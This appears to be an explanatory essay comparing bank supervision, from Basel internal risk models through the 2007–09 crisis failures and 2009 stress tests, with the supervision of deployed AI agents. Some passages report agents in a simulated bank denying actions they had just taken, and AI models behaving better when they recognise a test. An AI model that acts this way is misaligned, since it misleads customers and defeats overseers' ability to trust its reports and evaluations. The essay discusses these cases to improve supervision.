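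A bank's college is organised around one firm, which suits AI agents less well because many firms may run the same AI model. Suppose the fault wrongly rejects one claim in 20,000, and the Austrian subsidiary handles 40,000 claims a year. The FMA would see at most two cases a year and might reasonably treat them as clerical errors. If 30 insurers of the same size used the same version, there would be 60 cases, spread across colleges that do not talk to one another.

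A second college, for the developer, could bring those cases together. Under the banking model, an American authority would chair it, but no federal agency supervises AI developers continuously the way the Federal Reserve supervises banks. The AI Office would probably have to collect the European cases itself.

### What European authorities can share now

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 and gave the European Commission's AI Office a larger role. The Office oversees the developers of general-purpose AI models. Since August it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It is also the sole supervisor of many AI systems built on a model developed by the same company or corporate group.

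The German insurer built its own agents on another company's AI model, so a national authority would oversee the agents and the AI Office would oversee the model. If the insurer had bought finished agents from the model's developer, the AI Office would oversee the agents, but the insurer would still answer to national authorities for how it used them. At least two authorities would have to cooperate in both cases.

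They might do so slowly. If a national authority suspects a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The insurer could have changed AI models again by then. Reports may also go to the wrong country. For high-risk systems it supervises, the AI Office must pass reports of serious incidents to the country where the provider or its representative is based. For an American developer that could be Ireland, even if all the harm was in Austria. The Act treats the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk but does not list claims handling, so this reporting duty would probably not cover the wrongful rejections.

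Secrecy rules cause a further problem in banking. The European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, pointed out in a March opinion that national authorities enforcing the AI Act can send it their findings, but that it has no clear legal basis for sending back its own. Those authorities may therefore repeat an investigation it has already done, and the bank has to answer the same questions twice. The two sides could also give a bank conflicting instructions about a credit-scoring system. The European Central Bank asked legislators to let information flow both ways, though it conceded that this would not remove every conflict. The July amendments did not change the paragraph it wanted to rewrite. Its opinion concerns banks, not insurers, but a college for the German insurer would also need to know, before an incident, whether information can flow both ways.

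### Testing together

Governments' AI institutes already cooperate on testing agents. Their network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the network's third joint exercise, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes tested two AI models as agents in nine languages and used two others to judge the agents' behaviour. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, not to decide whether these particular agents were safe.

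*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) shows that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the AI models. Some other members ran tests too, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada doing so in any exercise. Kenya still contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so people who knew those languages could add knowledge that the leading institutes could not easily supply. The FMA's knowledge of Austrian claims would be useful to BaFin for the same reason.

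The network met in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members had finished their first guide to good practice and planned to work on agents next. Common methods would make it easier for BaFin and the FMA to trust each other's tests. But the institutes do not form a college, and membership in the network gives them no right to see an insurer's logs.

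### Secrecy and rivalry

National rivalry is likely to be a bigger obstacle with developers than with insurers. The United States belongs to the testing network but is not listed as a participant in the third exercise. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU has backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, while Washington resists international rules. American officials may worry that foreign inspectors will learn commercial or military secrets. Staffing is also a problem, as the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to Uuk.

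A college could do a lot without the most sensitive secrets. To protect Austrian customers, the FMA needs to know which version of the AI model has the fault, which claims it affects and when the insurer will fix it, but it does not need the developer's code. Similarly, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators reporting test results should explain their methods openly but withhold details that would help someone misuse an AI model.

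Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) suggest in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that Britain rely on credible safety assurances from foreign authorities where it can, but keep the power to act directly in an emergency. In the insurer's case, the FMA would normally accept BaFin's tests but could halt automated rejections in Austria the same day if something went wrong.

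As with the retailer's refund agents, a pause would cause delays but probably wouldn't bring down the firm, so BaFin would have less to lose by sharing bad news early than a bank's home supervisor does. There could be more to lose by sharing news of a fault in the AI model itself, because dozens of countries might switch off their agents at once, and the developer's government might want to protect an important company.

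## Supervisors come to rely on banks' own risk models, 1996 to 2007

In January 1996 the Basel Committee let banks use their own risk models to work out how much capital they needed against trading losses. It had proposed a standard formula in 1993, but banks asked to use their existing models instead. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) calls these models a valuable starting point. The models could allow for gains on one holding that offset losses on another, and the committee hoped that strict conditions on their use would improve how banks managed risk. The decision made use of banks' superior knowledge of their own trades, but banks also had the most to gain from a low estimate of the capital they needed.

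The figure was value at risk, the loss a bank should exceed only rarely over a given period. The committee set "rarely" at 1 per cent of the time and the period at ten trading days. Suppose a bank works out what its present holdings would have gained or lost on each of the last 1,000 trading days, and finds that it would have lost more than $2 million on ten of them. Its one-day value at risk is then $2 million. A common way to convert this to a ten-day figure is to multiply it by the square root of ten, which gives about $6.3 million. Value at risk does not show how large the losses would be on the worst 1 per cent of days. The one-day figure in this example would be $2 million whether the bank would have lost $2.1 million or $200 million on each of the ten worst days.

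The committee knew that such figures were often too low, because extreme price movements are more common than simple statistics suggest and the past can be a poor guide. It therefore required capital of about three times the average value at risk over the previous 60 trading days, which comes to $19 million in this example. Some banks objected that their risk models were too precise to need any multiplier.

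Under the 1988 rules, a loan to almost any company had a risk weight of 100 per cent, however risky the company was. Riskier companies paid more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer them. Basel II, a new set of international rules that the committee proposed in 2004, let large banks estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and hold more capital for riskier ones. Plosser and Santos (2014) show in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that a typical loan has a risk weight of about 90 per cent if the estimated chance of default is 1.5 per cent, and about 75 per cent if it is 0.8 per cent. At a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, the lower estimate reduces the capital required for a $100 million loan from $7.2 million to $6 million.

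Supervisors had to approve these risk models before banks could use them. This took a great deal of work, because many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of adjustable values between them.

### When under-reporting pays

Suppose a firm gains 10 million by under-reporting its risk, and pays a penalty of 50 million if its supervisor finds out. If it cares only about money, it will under-report whenever

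gain > chance of detection × penalty

The chance of detection must therefore exceed 20 per cent to make honesty the cheaper choice. In a crisis, however, a bank that is short of capital might value the same relief at 30 million, because new investors would demand very good terms. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 60 per cent, so the same penalty would deter less in a crisis, when accurate reports matter most.

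Supervisors had a fairly good check on banks' models of trading risk. A day on which a bank loses more than its reported value at risk counts as an exception, and an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. A bank with up to four exceptions in the past year keeps the multiplier of three, a fifth exception raises it to 3.4, and a bank with ten or more must use four, according to *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017).

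Suppose the bank in the example understates its value at risk by 12 per cent, which saves it about $2.3 million of capital. If its daily results follow a bell curve and are independent of one another, it should expect five exceptions a year, twice as many as before, but it has a 44 per cent chance of having four or fewer and escaping any penalty. If it has exactly five, the higher multiplier applies to the understated figure, so the bank must hold about $19 million, which is what an honest report would have required. Further exceptions raise the capital requirement again. Supervisors also watch banks with five or more exceptions more closely, but they can't assume that all of them are cheating, because an honest bank has an 11 per cent chance of reaching five through bad luck.

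The penalty still exists. The Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more capital after turbulent markets in the spring of 2025, as Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports. Basel II had no equivalent penalty for poor estimates of loan risk, and supervisors could not check those estimates daily.

### What banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the gradual introduction of Basel II in Germany to test whether banks under-reported the risk of their loans. Forty-five large banks chose to use their own risk estimates, but supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, one bank's estimate of a company's risk might therefore determine how much capital that bank needed, while another bank's estimate of the same risk had no effect on its capital requirement. For the same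 company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they determined capital requirements.

The low estimates were also wrong. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent. They charged higher interest on these loans than on those still under the old rules, which suggests they knew about the risk. Banks that were short of capital tended to report lower estimates than other banks did for the same company.

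These errors could have arisen without anyone falsifying a figure. Risk estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new rules, and the largest errors were in loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer who doubts a borrower's management has less reason to record those doubts if doing so will raise the bank's capital requirement.

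For trading risk, Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate risk models should produce. But the average rose from 0.09 per quarter in the calm years from 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. Volatile markets explain some of that increase, so the researchers compared banks within the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (roughly, a typical variation), the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter.

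Banks just past the threshold for a penalty had already incurred much of the cost, and they had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Outdated risk models could explain part of this difference, but it is hard to see why model quality would drop sharply between the fourth exception and the fifth.

Plosser and Santos compared 15 very large banks that had shared loans. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default for the same borrowers than banks with more capital did. The gap reached one percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33 per cent. The pattern was stronger for privately held companies, about which outsiders knew less. The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), keeps the main finding.

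Comparing banks cannot show which of them is right, and the evidence of bias is mixed. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large American banks also disagreed widely about how likely borrowers were to default, but only a few were consistently above or below the middle estimate.

Researchers caught these errors by comparing banks' reports with figures that the banks had less reason to distort, such as interest rates and actual losses. Supervisors of AI agents could make similar comparisons. For example, if a retailer reports that its agents send one wrong refund in 100,000 but keeps enough staff to correct one in 1,000, someone at the firm probably expects more errors than it reports.

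### What the developer and the deployer each know

A bank normally has both its risk model and the records of the loans the model covers. With AI agents, different firms often hold different parts of the equivalent information. The developer knows how it trained the AI model, which tests it ran and where the model did badly. It usually does not know what instructions a deployer has written, which tools the agent can use or how much harm a mistake would cause. The deployer knows these things but may know little about what changed in the latest version of the model.

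An AI developer and a bank can both report honestly and still mislead a supervisor. Suppose the developer reports that its model handled 92 per cent of test cases correctly under the bank's rules, and the bank reports that it uses this model. But the developer supplied the full rulebook in its tests, while the bank's agent, which runs on the model, has to look up rules with a search tool. The agent might get only 82 per cent of cases right, and neither firm would know.

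*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) found a difference of about this size. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, gave four AI models the same 156 customer requests in a simulated bank. The simulation's rules paraphrased European law on matters such as cancelling a loan within 14 days, though some were stricter than the law.

Each AI model ran inside five versions of the surrounding software, or harness. In the first, a fixed workflow did the checks before the model decided what to do. In the second, the model chose one action at a time. The other three changed the second by replacing the rulebook with a search tool, adding a long customer history, or having another copy of the model review every action and message. The table gives the share of cases each combination handled correctly.

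| AI model | Fixed workflow | One action at a time | Rules by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The Qwen model was the best of the four with a reviewer and the worst with a search tool, while the newer DeepSeek model's results hardly changed. A supervisor who saw only one harness's results could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model to trust. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently is suggestive but falls short of the usual statistical standard (p = 0.07). Huyut also used medium-sized models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and stronger ones might vary less.

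The reviewer reduced the share of cases with a violation from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent without making the agents refuse more valid requests. It did not reduce violations of the rule on cancelling loans, probably because the reviewing copy miscounted the days in the same way as the agent.

In about 26 per cent of violations, the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed. The customer's second message was scripted and assumed a refusal, which may have prompted this answer, so the true share could be lower. Still, an examiner who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, so examiners also need the log of actions.

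### AI models that recognise tests

Developers and outside researchers have found that AI models can sometimes tell when a task is a test, and that some behave better when they do. An inbox containing only the emails needed for the task might be enough to reveal the test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to pollute less when their software detected an emissions test. An AI model may learn a similar habit in training without anyone intending it.

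A developer's honest test results can then understate how often its AI model breaks rules. If a model breaks a rule once in 1,000 real runs but only once in 10,000 tests, running a million tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the real rate. Huyut did not examine this effect, so agents like the ones in the simulated bank might break rules more often with real customers than they did in the simulation.

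Supervisors can reduce the problem by building tests from real cases and comparing the results with logs of similar work. If an agent makes more mistakes with real customers than in tests, supervisors should give more weight to the logs. They should also be suspicious if its performance improves whenever a test begins.

### Asking whether a deployment is supervisable

*Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) argues that demanding more documents and validation from banks would be a poor way for supervisors to respond to all this. A traditional credit scorecard was a short list of factors that an examiner could understand. Banks now rent AI models that change often and may give different answers to the same question. If supervisors insist that every result be replicable, banks will choose AI models that are easy to document over better ones, or put off using AI.

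Juneja and Sane would ask instead whether a deployment is "supervisable", meaning that people can observe its outcomes, trace them to a cause and reverse them. For every decision, the bank would record the system's version, its inputs and any human intervention. It would try updates on a few cases first and keep a tested way to return to the old version. To look for bias, it could submit pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting race or gender. Supervisors would collect test cases from past incidents and run them on every important deployment.

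They give the example of a bank that uses AI to choose which late borrowers an employee phones. Total repayments rise, but one group receives fewer calls and falls further behind. Because the bank has kept some accounts on the old system, it can see the gap, trace it to a particular version of the AI and switch back the same day.

This standard works reasonably well for the late loan cancellations in Huyut's simulation. The log records the cancellation, and the bank can reinstate the loan. Finding the cause is harder, because a version number may show when the trouble started but not whether it came from the AI model, the instructions or a search tool. To find out, the bank would have to rerun the case, changing one part at a time.

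Some of an agent's actions can't be reversed, such as revealing a customer's balance to a spouse or telling a customer that the bank has filed a money-laundering report. Juneja and Sane would keep strict advance rules mainly for harms that spread across firms or become irreversible at machine speed. These disclosures are much smaller harms, but they are also permanent, so supervisors should judge an agent's permissions one by one. An agent could be allowed to cancel loans but need an employee's approval before it writes to anyone whose account is under investigation.

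Switching back the same day is also realistic only for common faults. The online retailer discussed earlier processes about 550 refunds a day through agents. If the old version kept handling 5 per cent of them, it would process about 27 a day. At a rate of one fault in every 2,000 refunds, it would produce one about every 73 days, so a side-by-side comparison would take many months to show whether the new version was worse.

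The deployer would also keep the records its supervisor relied on. If a high fault rate led to penalties, managers would gain by defining faults narrowly, much as banks gained from low estimates of default. Juneja and Sane want internal auditors to check the figures, but those auditors work for the same firm. It would be safer for supervisors to take the raw logs and count the faults themselves. Supervisors' own test cases would also help if they kept some secret and replaced them regularly, so that developers couldn't train AI models to pass them.

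### Repeating a run

Supervisors of agents have a large advantage over bank supervisors here. Engineers can replay a run, as with the retailer's refund agent, and may have the result within minutes, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay.

Stored logs also help. Huyut published the records of all 3,120 runs in the study, so anyone can recalculate the results without rerunning the AI models. Juneja and Sane are right that supervisors should not demand identical behaviour every time, but supervisors can still demand an assessment that other people can check.

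Repeat runs would also make under-reporting easier to detect. Behn and colleagues could compare estimates for the same company only because Germany had introduced its new rules in stages. A supervisor of agents could make a comparison at any time by giving a deployer's agent a set of requests and checking the results against the deployer's own report. With a gain of 10 million and a penalty of 50 million, these checks would need to catch only slightly more than one false report in five to make false reporting unprofitable on average.

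## What supervisors knew and did before the crisis of 2007 to 2009

American house prices began to fall in 2006, and during 2007 investors lost confidence in securities backed by mortgages. By the end of 2008, several of the largest financial firms in the United States and Britain had failed or survived only with government help. Official investigators later had access to the supervisors' files, which showed that examiners had recorded the critical weakness at some firms years earlier but had never looked for it at others.

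### Washington Mutual

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency for savings banks, supervised Washington Mutual (WaMu), a savings bank with more than $300 billion of assets. In 2005 WaMu's managers moved into riskier mortgages because they expected to earn more. They estimated that a subprime loan, one to a borrower with a poor credit record, was over seven times as profitable as an ordinary fixed-rate loan. WaMu also lent heavily through mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt. For 73 per cent of these, borrowers could state their income without proving it.

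Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) noticed careless lending at Washington Mutual (WaMu). The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) counts 545 findings that the OTS sent to WaMu from 2003 to 2008, many of them about this lending. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee refers to nearly 500 "serious deficiencies". That seems too strong, since the OTS put only 67 findings in its most serious class, though it expected WaMu to correct another 380.

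The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had ample staff examining Washington Mutual (WaMu). Its examination took 17,825 hours in 2003, and the one that began in January 2007 took 31,521 hours, the equivalent of roughly 17 people working full time for a year. Yet the OTS gave WaMu an overall rating of 2, meaning fundamentally sound, every year from 2001 to 2007. Examiners later said it would have been hard to lower their rating of WaMu's loans while borrowers were paying and the bank was making money. Under the OTS's own handbook, however, profits were not enough to justify a good score.

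The OTS also relied on WaMu's database to track whether the bank had fixed its problems, and in 2006 WaMu stopped marking which findings were repeats. From 2005 to 2007, while examiners repeated their complaints, WaMu made almost $618 billion in home loans. The OTS lowered WaMu's rating to 3 in February 2008, after the losses had started, and to 4 a week before it closed the bank that September. It never took formal enforcement action over WaMu's lending.

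The FDIC, which insured WaMu's deposits, was more worried than the OTS but had trouble getting permission to examine the bank. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that WaMu was very risky before it could examine the bank's records, but it needed those records to show the risk. The OTS resisted the FDIC's requests, then let it into the bank but limited its access to home loan files.

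John Reich, who ran the OTS from 2005 to 2009, blamed WaMu's failure on a bank run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors withdrew a net $16.7 billion in the eight days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. But WaMu had lost $3.2 billion in the second quarter of 2008, which gave depositors good reason to be nervous.

### Citigroup

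On 15 October 2007 Citigroup told the public that it had $13 billion of subprime exposure, but its board received a figure of $55 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, asked Citigroup's lawyer to explain the difference. The larger figure included about $16 billion of "super senior" debt, which had the first claim on payments from bundles of mortgage securities and therefore looked very safe. About $27 billion more was mainly liquidity puts, which were promises to buy such debt back if investors no longer wanted it.

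Examiners from the OCC, which supervised Citigroup's main bank, had reviewed both the puts and the super senior debt, but did not examine how much the bank could lose on them. *March to August 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, explains that they were checking whether the bank had obeyed an order about its dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The OCC had also found some weaknesses in Citigroup's risk management, and accepted its executives' assurances that they would improve it.

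The New York Fed supervised Citigroup, the parent company. The commission found no sign in the New York Fed's documents that its examiners had independently discovered how poor Citigroup's controls were. In April 2007 the New York Fed called Citigroup's risk management satisfactory and raised the company's rating. Both agencies downgraded Citigroup a year later, five months after it announced billions of dollars in losses.

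In May 2005 examiners from other regional Reserve Banks visited New York to check the quality of supervision there. The Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review* (2005) concludes that the Citigroup team was too small to supervise the firm continuously, though it gives no headcount. Urgent requests and compliance problems took up much of the team's time. On more than one New York team, members had served an average of less than 15 months, and some risk assessments were over a year old. The OCC could read the New York Fed's documents in a shared database but did not post its own there.

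The Federal Reserve's *Operations Review Report* (2009) repeats the complaint that supervisory work was late, although managers were already hiring for the Citigroup team when the reviewers came. Some of the delays occurred because managers had moved people to emergency work during the crisis. The report also found that staff usually changed the ratings of large firms once a year, even when a firm was visibly getting worse in between.

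### Northern Rock and RBS

In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets instead of on deposits. Those markets seized up in August 2007. In September the Bank of England had to lend Northern Rock money, and worried depositors queued outside its branches. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that about 18 months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that the bank needed only the lightest supervision and had lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three.

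The FSA's internal auditors published their conclusions about the supervision of Northern Rock in March 2008. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) says they found that the supervisory team had not pressed the bank's managers about how changing markets could affect its business, and that senior officials had not checked the team's work properly. There were too few supervisors, and *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that nobody kept records of some key meetings. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that the supervision had been unacceptable. But *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that he said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome.

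In 2007 Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) led a takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The information it had received beforehand amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD", according to the Financial Services Authority (FSA) report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). A year later the British government began putting money into RBS to save it, and it eventually invested £45.5 billion. The FSA's supervisors had already identified possible problems with the bank's management and culture. In October 2007 the supervision team consisted of half a manager and four team members, according to the breakdown that Stewart Hosie, a member of Parliament, gave the House of Commons (Hansard, *Royal Bank of Scotland (FSA Report)*, 2011).

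These numbers were deliberate. In June 2005 the FSA's chairman assured Tony Blair, then prime minister, that the agency used only a fraction of the staff that American agencies assigned to banks of similar size. Politicians wanted a "light touch", and the FSA thought that international capital rules would keep banks safe. It therefore gave low priority to whether banks could raise cash in a crisis and focused more on whether they treated customers fairly.

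The FSA's staff carried out its approach badly at Northern Rock, but at RBS they mostly followed it and the approach itself was wrong. More diligent supervision might have helped at Northern Rock, while at RBS much of the extra effort would have gone into the wrong questions. The FSA also had no formal say over the takeover, because the law did not require RBS to ask for approval. It concedes that it could arguably have blocked the deal indirectly if it had been really determined.

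### Lehman Brothers and AIG

Lehman Brothers was an investment bank, and its main supervisor was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose usual work is protecting investors. The SEC supervised Lehman and four similar firms under a programme they had joined voluntarily, and it had never kept full-time staff inside them.

The SEC required each firm to have enough cash to last a year without unsecured loans, but it assumed that the firms could still borrow against good securities in the repo market, where lenders hold securities as a guarantee for loans that often last a single night. In March 2008 many lenders refused to make even these loans to Bear Stearns, one of the five firms, because they did not want the trouble of selling the securities if the firm failed.

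The SEC and the Federal Reserve then sent teams into the remaining four firms and designed tests based on what had happened to Bear Stearns. These tests showed Lehman billions of dollars short of cash in May and again in June, although Lehman's own tests showed billions to spare. Supervisors therefore knew about the weakness at least three months before Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September. The SEC encouraged the investment banks to borrow for longer periods, while the Federal Reserve was there as an emergency lender, without a supervisor's powers.

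For months the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not share their conclusions with each other. The Federal Reserve later told the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner that the SEC had withheld two horizontal reviews. The SEC said these were only drafts. Christopher Cox, then head of the SEC, said the Federal Reserve was reluctant to share because firms might stop talking openly if they thought the SEC would punish them. The agencies signed an agreement to exchange information in July, more than three months after Bear Stearns collapsed.

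The insurance group AIG had a unit that sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower or security defaults. Several large banks had bought this protection for their mortgage securities, so each looked safer. When the securities lost value, AIG had to hand over cash to many of these banks at once, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion. State officials supervised AIG's insurance companies but not the unit that sold the swaps. Because AIG also owned a small savings bank, the group's federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), whose expertise was in mortgage lending.

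Congress had largely deregulated privately traded derivatives in 2000. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that traders did not have to report these contracts and that no agency oversaw the market. In August 2008 a Federal Reserve official wrote that his colleagues were still in the "early stages" of working out what would happen if an investment bank's derivatives contracts had to end suddenly.

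### Four faults

The table groups these cases by what went wrong with the supervision. Some of them appear more than once.

| Fault | Clearest examples | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor lacked the information | The New York Fed at Citigroup; the FDIC at WaMu | More experienced staff and a right to see records |
| It had the information and did not act | The OTS at WaMu; the FSA at Northern Rock | Deadlines with consequences, and managers who check that staff follow up |
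| It lacked the legal power | The FSA over RBS's takeover; the Federal Reserve at Lehman; state insurance officials at AIG | New laws |
| It looked at each firm alone and missed the risk they shared | The SEC's assumption about repo loans; AIG's contracts with many banks | Someone responsible for adding up the risks across firms |

Supervisors failed in different ways before the crisis, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. Ten more examiners at WaMu would probably only have produced a longer list of findings. Extra legal powers would not have helped much there either, because the OTS could already have issued a formal order. Learning more about ABN AMRO would not have given the FSA a formal right to stop RBS from buying it. Complete records on each bank that bought protection from AIG would have made every one of those banks look well protected.

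Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If every finding leads automatically to a penalty, supervisors will act more often, but firms will have a stronger reason to hide their problems. The Federal Reserve worried that sharing information with the SEC would have the same effect on firms.

Legal gaps can last for years after officials notice them. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, the British authorities realised in 2004 that they were poorly equipped to deal with a failing bank but did not treat fixing this as a priority.

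### Were the rules or the supervisors to blame?

Tarullo reports a fair degree of consensus that inadequate and outdated rules were the main cause of the crisis, along with the banks' own failures to manage risk. He accepts that supervisors also contributed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission is more critical of supervisors, concluding that they failed to identify and police the banks' weaknesses and often rated banks satisfactory until just before they collapsed.

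RBS is good evidence that the rules were at fault. By the stricter international standards that followed the crisis, its best-quality capital at the end of 2007 was about 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Those standards require at least 9.5 per cent from a bank like RBS in normal times. The FSA calculates that they would have stopped RBS from bidding for ABN AMRO. American law would have obliged the OTS to step in if WaMu's capital had fallen below certain levels, but WaMu officially had plenty of capital until the day it closed. As the previous section showed, banks could also lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models.

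Mortgage rules were weak too, partly because officials chose not to strengthen them. Congress had given the Federal Reserve the power to restrict abusive home loans, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission says the Fed made only minimal changes, which applied to a narrow group of expensive mortgages.

Weak rules made supervisors' work harder. Roger Cole, who headed supervision at the Federal Reserve Board, told the commission that it was very hard to challenge a bank like Citigroup when it was earning billions of dollars a quarter and its capital was far above the minimum. An examiner who thought the minimum was too low could cite little except personal opinion. Cole's predecessor, Richard Spillenkothen, recalled that supervisors knew early intervention might look heavy-handed or inconsistent with the Federal Reserve's "public posture". He also said they feared that a public order against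 a bank might start a run.

These explanations excuse the OTS less than they excuse the other supervisors. Its examiners could object to unverified incomes without a new capital rule, and they did so year after year. They could also have lowered WaMu's rating under their existing handbook. WaMu supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's fee income, which is one reason critics suspect capture, in which a supervisor gradually comes to serve the firms it supervises.

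The rules probably explain more of the crisis than poor supervision does. Thin capital was a problem at many banks in several countries, under supervisors with very different habits and numbers of staff. Poor supervision better explains why WaMu could keep making the same kinds of bad loans for years. But the inquiries mostly studied firms that failed or needed rescuing, so they would have missed any bank that survived because an examiner persuaded it to stop making such loans before the crisis. Some witnesses also had reputations to protect, and an agency that blames international rules spreads the blame among many others.

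### Would supervisors of AI agents make the same mistakes?

Suppose a food wholesaler tells its supervisor that 12 of its agents can make payments. Another 60 cannot, but they can change a supplier's bank details, and every Friday an ordinary program sends money to whatever account is on file. The wholesaler may have answered honestly, but its figure leaves out most of the danger, much as Citigroup's $13 billion did. A better question is which agents can cause money to leave the firm, directly or indirectly. Examiners could check the answer in a sealed copy of the wholesaler's systems by having an agent change an account number and seeing where the next payment goes.

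**Failure to act** is probably the fault a new supervisor would be most likely to repeat. Suppose a hospital group uses agents to reschedule appointments, and examiners find that nobody checks when an agent postpones a patient whom a doctor has marked as urgent. The managers promise to fix this. A year later they have not, but no patient has come to harm and the agents are saving a lot of money. An examiner who wanted to be strict would face the same argument that the examiners at WaMu faced.

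The supervisor could decide in advance what will happen if the hospital doesn't fix the problem. The original finding might state that on 1 June the agents will lose permission to move urgent appointments unless they have passed a test run by the examiners. The supervisor would then not have to rely on the hospital's own list of completed repairs. As with the retailer's refund agents, suspending one permission is easy to reverse, so supervisors would have less excuse for waiting than the OTS did.

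A supervisor without enough legal power may be unable to act on what its examiners find. For example, a payroll company might join a voluntary supervision programme to reassure its customers. Examiners might then discover that its agents will change the account an employee's wages are paid into if they receive a convincing email. If the examiners asked the company to suspend this permission, it could leave the programme instead. Even with better examiners, the supervisor would need a law that made supervision compulsory and allowed it to suspend a permission quickly.

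Suppose 40 freight companies use agents that run on the same AI model. Each plans to switch to the same second provider if the first fails, and each would need 5 per cent of the second provider's spare capacity. An examiner who looked at any one plan would approve it. But if the first provider failed, the 40 companies together would need twice the spare capacity available. The SEC made a similar mistake when it assumed that each investment bank could always borrow against good securities.

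A supervisor could find this with little effort through a horizontal examination, by asking all 40 companies which provider they planned to use and how much capacity they needed, then comparing the total with what the provider could supply. If the provider's capacity fell short, some of the companies could arrange a different backup or keep enough staff to book freight by telephone.

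## Stress tests, from 2009

By early 2009, after failures such as Washington Mutual's, few investors trusted the capital figures that large American banks published. Outsiders could not tell which banks were close to insolvency, so they were reluctant to invest in any of them, and banks short of capital were cutting back on loans. In February the Treasury announced that supervisors would run a stress test on each of the largest banks, estimating how it would fare in a specified severe scenario.

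Stress tests existed before 2009. The SEC's tests had shown Lehman Brothers short of cash in 2008, but the public never saw the results. In 2009 supervisors gave every bank in the test the same scenario, compared the results and published them bank by bank.

### The American test

The 19 companies in the test each had more than $100 billion of assets, and together they held about two-thirds of the assets in American banking. Supervisors asked what would happen to them over two years if the recession was worse than forecasters expected. In this scenario the economy shrank by 3.3 per cent in 2009, unemployment averaged 8.9 per cent that year and 10.3 per cent the next, and house prices fell by 22 per cent and then by another 7 per cent. The banks estimated their own losses, and more than 150 examiners, analysts and economists then checked the estimates and changed many of them.

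The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a bank has capital of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000, so its ratio is 10 per cent. In the scenario it loses 70 on bad loans and earns 30 from the rest of its business:

100 − 70 + 30 = 60

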